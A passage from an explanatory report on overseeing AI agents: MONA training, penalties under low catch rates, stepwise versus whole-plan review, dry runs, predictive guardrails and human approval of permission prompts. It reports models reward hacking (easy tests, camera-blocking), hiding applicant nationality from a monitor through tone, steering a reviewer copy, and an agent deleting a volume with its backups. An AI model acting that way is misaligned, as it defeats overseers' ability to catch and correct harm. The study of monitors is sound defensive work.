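r(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

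MONA trains it to maximise

rᴵ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + rᴬ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the reviewer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The reviewer makes this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only if the reviewer can see in advance why they should.

For example, suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The reviewer checks only that each test is correct, so it gives thorough tests and easy tests the same reward, 0.9. The program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are easy. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA uses only the 0.9 when it trains the first step, so the agent has no incentive to write easy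 tests, even if the reviewer doesn't notice that they are too easy.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this test with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on good tests that were not used in training.

In the second environment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow matched the right decision only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost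 never flagged the rewritten text. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decision.

The monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality may not be why the model hid it. *MONA three month later*, an update from the research team, reports that in one run the team had accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. The team suspects that earlier safety training had already taught the model to avoid open bias.

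The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. In the published results for a neural network agent, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of runs. MONA led to it in none, and the agent did the task as intended in 99.9%. When MONA training started from an agent that already used the trick, the agent unlearned it.

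MONA would not stop every hidden harmful step. If the accountant approves the administrator role because it looks like a sensible way to read the bills, MONA rewards the planner for choosing it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not prevent an individual bad action that earns approval, and that an agent still has an incentive to influence the reviewer's opinion. They recommend making each step small enough for the reviewer to judge accurately. MONA also removes the reward for setting up a harmful combination of steps, but an agent may still produce one by accident.

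How the reviewer forms its approval also matters. In one loan experiment, the researchers based approval of the first step on the outcome after a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The agent quickly learned to steer that copy with its tone, and the trick came back. This complicates the case for giving reviewers more facts. Running a program before approving it helps a reviewer catch bugs, but if the result also feeds into the planner's training reward, the planner can again earn reward by fooling the test.

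MONA can also reduce performance, because the planner gets no extra reward for a brilliant step that the reviewer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top Go players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still notice and correct.

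The original Camera Dropbox results relied on approval computed from a policy already known to behave well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this with approval from simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best run showed no camera-blocking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, but it suggests that building a useful approval signal will take work.

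### Raising the penalty when the catch rate is low

A reviewer who catches a harmful step only occasionally might still deter it with a large enough penalty. Saunders proposes this in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* as a way to judge a planner that knows something the reviewer does not. He takes the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is.

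Saunders's example is a planner that writes essays using a library and might copy from a book. Suppose the library has 10,000 books and the reviewer has time to compare the essay with 500 of them, chosen at random. If the planner copied from one book, the reviewer has a 5% chance of finding it. Let *G* be what the planner gains by copying, *p* the catch rate and *L* the penalty. If a planner that is caught also loses the gain, copying is worth

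(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

on average. This is negative when *L* is greater than *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With *p* at 0.05, the penalty must exceed 19*G*. At 0.01 it must exceed 99*G*, and at zero no penalty is large enough.

The library example works well because books are chosen at random, which gives every copied essay the same known chance of detection, but a reviewer may catch some kinds of hidden harmful step every time and others never. For the reviewer who recognises nine kinds out of ten, a penalty based on the average catch rate of 90% need only be slightly more than *G*/9, and the planner would never incur it for the tenth kind.

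Overestimating the catch rate is also dangerous. If the reviewer believes the rate is 20% when it is really 5%, the reviewer will set the penalty at about 4*G*, and the harmful step will still gain the planner 0.75*G* on average. Saunders suggests using a low estimate to be safe, but this makes the penalty larger and false alarms more harmful.

Suppose a harmless step is also worth *G*, and a penalty of 19*G* is applied to the planner whenever the reviewer rejects a step. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a harmless step is worth 0.8*G* on average. At 5% it is worth nothing, and at 10% the planner loses an average of *G* per harmless step, so it would do better to refuse all work. False alarms matter much less when the catch rate is high, because a smaller penalty is enough. With the rates GPT-5-mini achieved on household actions, the penalty needs to be only about 0.03*G*.

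The calculation also assumes that the planner understands the penalty before it is ever caught, which Saunders states as a condition. A planner that learns by trial and error may take a long time to learn about the penalty. At a catch rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that its first 20 harmful steps all go unpunished, and each one reinforces the harmful behavior. If 1% of its steps are harmful, it receives a deserved penalty about once in 2,000 steps. A false alarm rate of only 1% would add about 20 undeserved penalties in the same 2,000 steps. The reviewer would also miss 19 harmful steps for every one it caught, so this training would have to take place somewhere the steps could do no damage.

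Finally, a penalty cannot directly deter a planner that does not know the step is harmful. A planner that is sure a volume holds only test data expects no penalty for deleting it. If it has some doubt, a large penalty may lead it to check first, but may also lead it to avoid useful work. Saunders describes a planner that could write a valuable essay on Shakespeare but writes about an obscure blog post instead, because it worries that the Shakespeare essay would accidentally resemble one of the many books about him. He adds that an uncertain planner would have reason to prefer actions whose faults, if any, are harder to detect.

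Another approach, from Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, is to reward the planner for teaching the reviewer something new. The planner submits each action with an explanation. The reviewer scores the action before reading the explanation, then rewards the planner for anything in the explanation that the reviewer could not have worked out itself. A planner that knows about a harmful step the reviewer would miss gets the most reward by proposing it and explaining the harm. The reviewer then recognises steps of that kind and stops approving them.

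This could raise the catch rate above zero, which matters because no penalty can make up for a catch rate of zero. But Saunders notes that the planner may be able to use a deceptive strategy for some time before it can explain it well, and that some explanations may not help the reviewer recognise the next case. The method also requires the planner to know about the danger, so it would not have helped with an agent that had guessed what a volume contained.

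## Should a reviewer judge each step or the whole plan?

In *stepwise review*, the reviewer judges each step by itself and rejects the plan if any step fails. In *whole-plan review*, the reviewer judges all the steps together, in order and in context. Small steps are easier to judge, which is why Farquhar and colleagues recommended them for MONA, but stepwise review can miss a danger that arises only when the steps are combined.

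In the burner plan, the first step is turning on the burner and the second is putting napkins beside the stove. A stepwise reviewer who has only the starting photograph judges both steps as if the burner were off, but the danger lies in putting napkins beside the stove when the burner is on.

To see the danger, a reviewer needs a model of how the kitchen works. In *STPA intro* (2018), a set of slides for engineers, the safety engineer John Thomas lists what such a model contains for any person or computer that controls a system. It includes the current state, the ways the state can change, and the relationships that must hold between the system's parts. In the kitchen, the burner is off, turning the knob makes it hot, and paper must stay away from a hot burner. A reviewer who lacks any of these facts may approve the plan. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024), another set of slides,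 adds that accidents often happen when the controller's model is wrong. For example, the PocketOS agent wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment.

Stepwise review also accumulates false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of harmless steps, and these errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of harmless 20-step plans. To reject only 5% of such plans, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per step.

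### A test on household plans

*PlanGuard*, the source of the burner example, describes a test of whole-plan review. Chen and colleagues combined 28 scenes, including household ones, with 12 types of hazard, and wrote pairs of tasks for each combination. In each pair, a single difference in the instruction or the surroundings made one task risky. This makes it harder for a detector to succeed by learning, say, that kitchens are dangerous. They generated a picture of each scene and had six AI planners write plans for the tasks.

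Three AI judges, given a hint about the intended hazard, then labelled every plan safe or unsafe by majority vote. Human experts who relabelled 1% of the training plans without seeing the votes agreed with the majority 96% of the time. For the test set, experts reviewed every label and removed plans that were mislabelled or that they could not decide on. The remaining 1,992 plans are therefore probably clearer than the ones a reviewer would meet in practice.

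Half the test plans are unsafe, so guessing is 50% accurate. Chen and colleagues published each reviewer's accuracy and F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of rejections that are correct. The catch and false alarm rates below are calculated from those two figures.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard-2B, whole plan | 87.2% | 87% | 13% |
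| GPT-5.5, whole plan | 79.8% | 68% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, whole plan | 79.5% | 86% | 27% |
| EMBGuard-2B, each step | 60.9% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 4, whole plan | 57.0% | 19% | 5% |

PlanGuard-2B is a small model that Chen and colleagues trained on 13,692 other plans from the same production process. Some of its lead over the general models may come from learning this dataset's criteria for safe and unsafe plans. Its lead was smaller on hazard types missing from its training, where its accuracy was 84.8% and GPT-5.5's was 80.0%.

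GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.5 approved nearly a third of the unsafe plans and Claude Opus 4.6 approved about a seventh. Claude Opus 4.6 also rejected three times as many safe plans as GPT-5.5 did. Llama Guard 4, a filter built to detect harmful text and images, approved most of the unsafe plans, presumably because a plan to put napkins near a stove contains nothing offensive.

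EMBGuard-2B, the stepwise reviewer, caught as many unsafe plans as PlanGuard-2B but also rejected 65% of the safe ones. We would expect more false alarms from a stepwise reviewer because it can raise one at every step. However, EMBGuard-2B is also a different model with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stepwise review.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods using the same model in a smaller test of 50 pairs of plans. The plans in each pair shared an instruction and a starting picture. In the unsafe plan of each pair, every step looked safe by itself, and the danger came from the order of the steps or from what an earlier step had changed. PlanGuard-2B reached 56% accuracy when it judged each step against the starting picture and 67% when it judged whole plans.

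The published scores imply that the model caught 30 of 50 unsafe plans when it reviewed each step separately and 44 when it reviewed the whole plan. The number of safe plans it rejected rose from 24 to 27. Whole-plan review therefore made the model much better at catching dangers that arise between steps, but it also rejected more than half of the safe plans. Its 30 catches under stepwise review probably reflected little understanding of the dangers, since it rejected 24 safe plans too.

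This is modest evidence for whole-plan review. With 100 plans, the 95% confidence interval around 67% runs from about 57% to 75%, and a smaller version of the detector improved by only two percentage points. The models had also been trained on whole plans, so single steps were unlike their training data. Chen and colleagues did not run GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 or the other general models on these 100 plans, which leaves open how well a leading model detects dangers of this kind.

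### When the first step reveals almost nothing

The same problem arises in computer tasks. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 tasks whose steps each look legitimate but together cause harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files. They gave four small safety classifiers a description of the first step, then of the first two steps, and so on up to the complete task.

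The classifiers flagged between 0.9% and 4.1% of the tasks when they saw only the first step, and between 15.3% and 27.0% when they saw all the steps. One of them, Llama Guard 3, flagged 35% when it saw four steps, but that figure covers only the 1,296 tasks with at least four. Every task was harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often the classifiers flag harmless ones.

Seeing more of the plan clearly helped, but these classifiers would still have let most of the tasks through. The result doesn't carry over to leading models acting as reviewers, because the classifiers were small by current standards (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) and read descriptions of the tasks without seeing what an agent did. Three of them were different sizes of the same model and scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another on the complete tasks. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that performance was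 limited by the training data, not model size.

A low catch rate at the first step doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake, because there may be no harm yet to find. The researchers also had agents carry out the tasks, then asked a larger model that had been told the harmful goal whether harm had occurred. For one agent, the larger model flagged harm in 30% of runs after the first step and 64% after the last.

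### Judging the next step in light of the earlier ones

A reviewer can judge a whole plan only if the agent writes one, and many agents never do. A coding agent often chooses its next command only after reading the result of the previous one. Even an agent with a written plan may abandon it after running into a locked file or a credential that doesn't work.

A reviewer can then judge only the next step, but with a record of everything that has happened so far. In the kitchen, this reviewer judges *a₂* in *s₁*, and can see that the burner is on and that the robot is about to put napkins beside it. The failure in the burner example comes from judging a step against an outdated view of the kitchen, which a stepwise reviewer can avoid.

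In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to review in this way. It reads the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier actions and their results, and the action the agent proposes. Much of its training data consists of matched examples that share the same history up to a decision, where one continues with a harmful action and another with a safe one. Other examples use the same tools for harmless work, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as suspicious.

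StepGuard averaged 84.8% accuracy on two sets of single-step judgements, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4. It scored 95.7% on one set but only 73.8% on the other, where Llama Guard 3, an ordinary content filter, scored 82.2%.

Zheng and colleagues also put StepGuard in front of a working agent. On two benchmarks in which an attacker tries to redirect the agent, it cut the attacks' average success rate by 77.3%, from about 23% to about 5%. The agent's score on harmless tasks dropped by only 2.8 points. On a third benchmark, where users ask for harmful things, the agent's score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but its completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

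These results support stepwise review, but they mostly concern attacks and harmful requests, which leave traces in the record that an honest mistake does not. StepGuard's success against attackers is therefore weak evidence that it would have stopped the PocketOS deletion.

A reviewer who judges one step at a time may also discover a danger too late. Suppose a plan removes a building's old smoke alarms in one step and installs new ones in the next. The reviewer approves the removal, then learns that the new alarms are faulty and rejects the installation. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they leave the building without smoke alarms. A reviewer who had read the whole plan could have asked for a check of the new alarms before approving the removal of the old ones.

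When there is a plan, it is probably safest to review all of it before work starts, then review each step against the actual state of the work at that point. The first review can find steps that are dangerous to leave half finished, and the later reviews can respond to surprises. Doing both requires more reviewing and creates more opportunities for false alarms.

### Questions that engineers ask about consequences

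A reviewer who reads the whole plan can still miss a harmful step if they don't think to ask the right question. Engineers in other fields use checklists to prompt such questions. In a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, a team combines each feature of a process, such as the flow through a pipe, with a series of guide words to identify what could go wrong. The international standard for the method is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). Risky Thinking's *Guide Words* lists common guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "early", "late", "before" and "after". Applying "more" to flow, for example, leads the team to ask what would happen if too much liquid came through.

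The guide words describe departures from what the designers intended. HAZOP therefore suits the burner plan poorly, because that plan is dangerous when the robot follows it exactly. A team might still find the danger by applying the guide word "as well as" to the objects near the stove, but only if they thought to treat those objects as a feature of the process.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, fits better. Nancy Leveson developed the theory behind it, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it. According to the summary in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the theory is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken part. The analyst therefore looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. *STPA Scenarios New Approach*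 (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a computer that shifts a vehicle into park while it is moving. The same command is correct when the vehicle has stopped.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to AI systems, sets out four types of unsafe control action. Here they are with examples from the burner plan:

| Type | What could happen in the kitchen |
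|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The robot never turns the burner off |
| An action causes a hazard | The robot puts napkins beside a lit burner |
| An action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The robot turns the burner off but puts the napkins down before it has cooled |
| An action lasts too long or stops too soon | The burner stays on until a pan boils dry |

Swapping the two steps would not make the plan safe, because turning on a burner with napkins beside it is also dangerous. The kitchen needs a rule that no paper may be beside the stove unless every burner is off and cool. A stepwise reviewer can check this rule before each step, as long as they know the current state of the kitchen. In this way, STPA can turn a danger that arises from a combination of steps into a condition on each step.

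A reviewer can catch the missing action, however, only by reading to the end of the plan and seeing that the robot never turns the burner off. A reviewer who sees one step at a time can't reject a step that isn't there, and doesn't know whether it will come later.

The method takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios explaining how they might arise. That is still far fewer than the 1,048,575 combinations of steps in a 20-step plan, because the analyst considers each action only in the contexts that matter. The saving depends on the analyst choosing the right contexts.

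Language models can do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working through a similar checklist for an example system. But a checklist supplies only questions, and an accountant could ask whether granting the administrator role might cause a hazard without knowing the answer. A model that answers for the accountant can also go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such AI tools, and one hazard it identifies is that a tampered system description steers the analysis.

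### Trying a step on a copy

When a reviewer can't tell from a step's text what it will do, they can sometimes find out by running it on a copy. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. The command takes its instructions from a file in the project, so exactly the same text can delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

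Their system, Caper, deals with each command as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, usually about a kilobyte long.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
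5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked an agent for a database migration, and the agent's command also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 tasks from a benchmark called SABER. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the other systems and 19.7% with no approval. They also built 102 dangerous tasks in which the agent runs a tool that deletes or overwrites an important file. Each had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for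 the existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe versions.

They then varied what the reviewing model saw in addition to the conversation:

| Extra information | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Effects that the same model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Effects observed by running the command | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented harm at least as well as running the command and observing them (the difference was four tasks out of 102). But prediction didn't make the reviewer any less likely to block harmless commands. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the reviewer uncertain, and an uncertain reviewer tends to block. Running the command removed that uncertainty. The effect sizes are based on a single run of each task.

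A good report of effects doesn't make up for a reviewer's poor judgement. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the reviewer, giving it the observed effects reduced its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The reviewer had apparently been preventing some harm just by blocking so much.

Dry runs also can't show effects outside the copy. In the PocketOS case, the volume was on Railway's servers. Caper would have recorded an attempt to connect to Railway, but not that the backups were inside the volume. A reviewer might have blocked the command because of the connection alone, but blocking every connection would stop a lot of useful work. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a command may behave differently the next time it runs, and that an attacker could split the harm across several commands that each look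 harmless. A reviewer judging one step at a time could still miss that harm, even with better evidence about each step.

### When a simulation repeats the reviewer's mistake

When an action is hard to reproduce for testing, developers often have a language model predict its consequences. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. In one arrangement, the agent could request a prediction and could ignore it. In another, a prediction of harm blocked the action, and the agent had to propose a new one.

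On computer tasks, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models tested by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but used about 6.3 times as much text processing as having no predictions. On household tasks, it increased the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for only one of the four models. Optional predictions helped less, and lowered two models' safety scores on the computer tasks.

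The predictions tended to be less accurate for later steps. Several models identified a much smaller share of risky cases after the first step, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most steps were harmless. This is a serious weakness for whole-plan review, where the reviewer most needs to know what will happen several steps later.

Some of the safety improvement may also have come from something other than foresight. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of the predictions for one model with irrelevant text, its safety score was 3.5 points higher than with the real predictions, but its task completion was 10.5 points lower. When they reversed the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to cause harm, so safety scores are hard to interpret without completion scores.

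Replacing the predictions with real trial runs of each action did not help that model either. Its safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 with predictions. This test differed from Caper's, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In the tasks with safe twins, a single command did the damage and a trial run exposed it. Zhao and colleagues scored whole sequences of actions, and a trial of one action doesn't show what the agent will do with the result.

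By default, the same model chose the actions and predicted their consequences in this study. This is a particular problem for honest mistakes, because the prediction may repeat the planner's mistake and seem to confirm the plan to a reviewer who relies on it. In one trace, the agent went ahead without further checks after a prediction of zero risk. An obvious remedy is to use a different model for the predictions. When Zhao and colleagues tried two others with one of the agents, blocking still improved safety and still reduced the number of tasks completed.

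A separate predictor still needs the relevant facts. *SafePred* (2026) describes one of these systems and reports that it improved safety, but also found that smaller open models often lacked the knowledge to predict outcomes and flagged reasonable exploration as a serious risk. It concludes from an analysis of failures that the predictions are limited by the model's reasoning and the safety policy it is given. If the policy doesn't mention backups, the predictor may correctly predict that a step will delete them but not flag it as a risk.

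Simulations built by engineers can have the same gaps. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that responds to attacks on a computer network and first tries each response on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network. The twin is meant to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find one another by name. Isolating it would look sensible if the server were infected. But if the engineers forgot to record that a hospital's phones depend on a certain server, the twin will show the phones working after the agent disconnects it. A reviewer who relies on the same records will not notice the error.

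One protection is to limit what the agent may do based on a simulation. The agent in *SENTINEL-RL* can take only reversible actions on its own, such as ending a login session, and it must prepare instructions for undoing each one. Permanent changes, such as wiping data, need a human's approval.

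## How often do people catch a dangerous step?

Leaving permanent changes to a human protects the user only if the human notices the dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this on 1,053 paid professional testers and published the results in August 2026. The testers worked on a coding task with Claude Code in a test environment. Before running a command, Claude Code showed a *permission prompt*, a short message asking for approval. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

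The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. With that many testers, chance could shift the figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention as they approve many mostly harmless requests. But fatigue within the session accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved 874. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at a random point in the session. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

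The same people might do better or worse at work. They were not working in their own code, and a mistake had no consequences for them. Some may have seen the danger and approved the command anyway, because it could do no real damage in a test environment. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and people tend to take more care when they feel watched. Anthropic also described the commands as "clearly dangerous", so people would presumably catch fewer harmful steps that were hidden.

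Anthropic was testing its own replacement for human approval. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. It also doesn't give the testers' false alarm rate.

### Rejecting a plan without seeing the danger

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many users are approving by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

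Testers in the study who had already answered 50 prompts rejected a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time, hardly more often than users reject prompts in general. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but after 50 prompts the content of the command seems to have made little difference to whether testers approved it.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The 3% rejection rate covers only the prompts that people still see.

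Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users examine plans more closely. This is plausible because users usually see a plan before the work starts, when they are still thinking about what they want.

However, users may reject a harmful plan for reasons unrelated to the harm, such as Claude misunderstanding the request, picking a tool they dislike or proposing too much work. Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 contain a hidden harmful step, and users reject 39% of all plans for reasons like these. They would reject about four of the 10 harmful plans by chance, so their catch rate would be about 39% even though nobody noticed any danger.

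Such a rejection also doesn't keep the user safe for long. The planner will revise the plan to meet the objection, and the harmful step may still be in the version the user approves. A user who sends back the billing plan because they want weekly figures could get a new plan with weekly figures and the same administrator role.

### Dangers that hardly ever appear

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment that imitated airport screening. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, and the researchers varied how often a tool was there. When tools were rarer, the volunteers spent less time searching and missed a larger share of them.

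According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of searches. The paper also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those are the highest rates from separate studies, so they are weak evidence of which profession is better at searching.

Detection depends on how common each kind of danger is, as well as on how common dangers are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found a roughly logarithmic relationship, in which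 each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

A user can therefore get plenty of practice at spotting danger in general but almost none with the particular kind they are facing. For example, a programmer may see a risky deletion every week but come across a storage volume that contains its own backups only once in a career.

The searchers in these experiments knew what a tool looked like, and it was somewhere in the picture, whereas a person reviewing a plan has to work out what each command will do. Rarity makes people look less carefully, but even a careful reviewer may approve a hidden harmful step.

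Some misses in picture searches are also hasty answers, which people can notice and take back if they get the chance. An approved command usually runs at once, leaving no time to take it back. A delay of a few seconds with a cancel button might let some users undo a hasty approval, though it wouldn't help the accountant who approved the administrator role after thinking about it.

Airports try to offset the rarity of real weapons by inserting pictures of fake ones into the X-ray images of real bags. A coding tool could similarly show a fake dangerous command occasionally, then tell the user whether they had caught it. Anthropic's study did the first part, showing fake dangerous commands without running anything dangerous. Fake commands would also provide a running estimate of how often the user catches dangerous ones. Ordinary approvals can't provide that estimate because nobody knows how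 many of them were mistakes.

Some laboratory evidence supports this idea. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a later study in which Wolfe and others tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets. The only method that raised the catch rate was to interrupt the ordinary searches with bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but it also raised the false alarm rate. Making people answer more slowly did not help, and neither did adding frequent targets in the hope that people would then notice the rare ones.

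A short practice session may therefore work better than a fake command every few days. Keeping dangerous prompts common all day would be very disruptive. Someone who sees 100 harmless prompts a day would need 11 fake commands for about a tenth of all prompts to be dangerous, and people in the laboratory still missed many targets at that frequency.

Practice also covers only the kinds of danger that designers think to plant. A user who practises on fake deletions will probably reject more deletions, including harmless ones, but may be no more likely to question a cloud role.

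### Trusting the agent

When an agent asks to run a command, it is also recommending that command, and people tend to rely too heavily on recommendations from machines. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of experiments, describes two forms of this overreliance. *Automation complacency* means checking an automatic system too little. *Automation bias* means giving its advice too much weight, for example by following it when other evidence shows it is wrong.

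Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Users often face this competition in coding sessions because they read documentation or write other code while the agent works, and each prompt interrupts them. If competition for attention is the main problem, a person whose only job is to review should catch more dangerous steps than the testers did.

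Anthropic's study cannot show how much of the 86.4% miss rate came from testers trusting the agent. The dangerous command was also rare, and some testers may not have understood it. Researchers could separate these causes by showing every tester the same command at the same point, but telling half of them that a new colleague had proposed it. If that half rejected it more often, the difference would measure how much testers deferred to the agent.

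Deferring to an agent can be reasonable. If an agent's cloud settings are right 999 times in 1,000, an accountant who can't judge them will usually do best by accepting them, but won't be able to tell which setting is wrong.

This makes it hard to predict how human review will change as agents improve. A better agent proposes fewer harmful steps, but the user may catch a smaller share of them because they are rarer and the user has more reason to trust the agent. Suppose an agent used to propose 10 harmful steps in every 10,000, and its user caught 20% of them. A new version proposes five, and the user catches only 10%. The number that get through drops from 8 to 4.5, so the user is safer despite being a worse reviewer. They would be less safe only if the share of harmful steps they missed rose by a larger factor than the number proposed fell.

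### Looking at a flaw without recognising it

Experiments on human code reviewers help show whether they miss flaws through inattention or lack of knowledge. Researchers can plant a flaw, see who misses it, then tell those reviewers that something is wrong and let them look again.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people each review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Of these reviewers, 105 reported at least three years of professional experience. The researchers did not mention security at first. There were two versions of the code, each with a flaw caused by not checking what a user typed in.

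In one version, the flaw allowed *SQL injection*, a textbook problem many programmers have studied, where text from a user ends up acting as an instruction to the database. In the other version, an employee could buy a negative number of extra days off, and the company would pay the employee instead of charging them. Seeing this required no specialist knowledge, and all the relevant code was on the page.

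| Flaw | Found at first | Found after a warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Negative days (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

The warning told reviewers that the code contained a security flaw, but not what kind or where. Of the 28 people who first missed the SQL injection, 13 then found it. Those 13 apparently knew enough to spot it but had not been thinking about security, though a second look alone may have helped. Of the 52 who first missed the negative number, only 7 found it on the second attempt.

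The negative number of days is more like a hidden harmful step than the SQL injection is. A reviewer can't recognise it from a familiar pattern and has to imagine what the program would do with a strange input. Two thirds of the reviewers missed it even after being told to look for problems. Some said they had mistaken a different, ordinary bug for the security flaw. This could easily happen with a plan too, since a reviewer who has found one problem may feel that the job is done.

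People also don't usually look for security problems without a reason. Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws. They also cite an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues (2013) in which reviewers were relatively ineffective even when asked to review web applications specifically for security.

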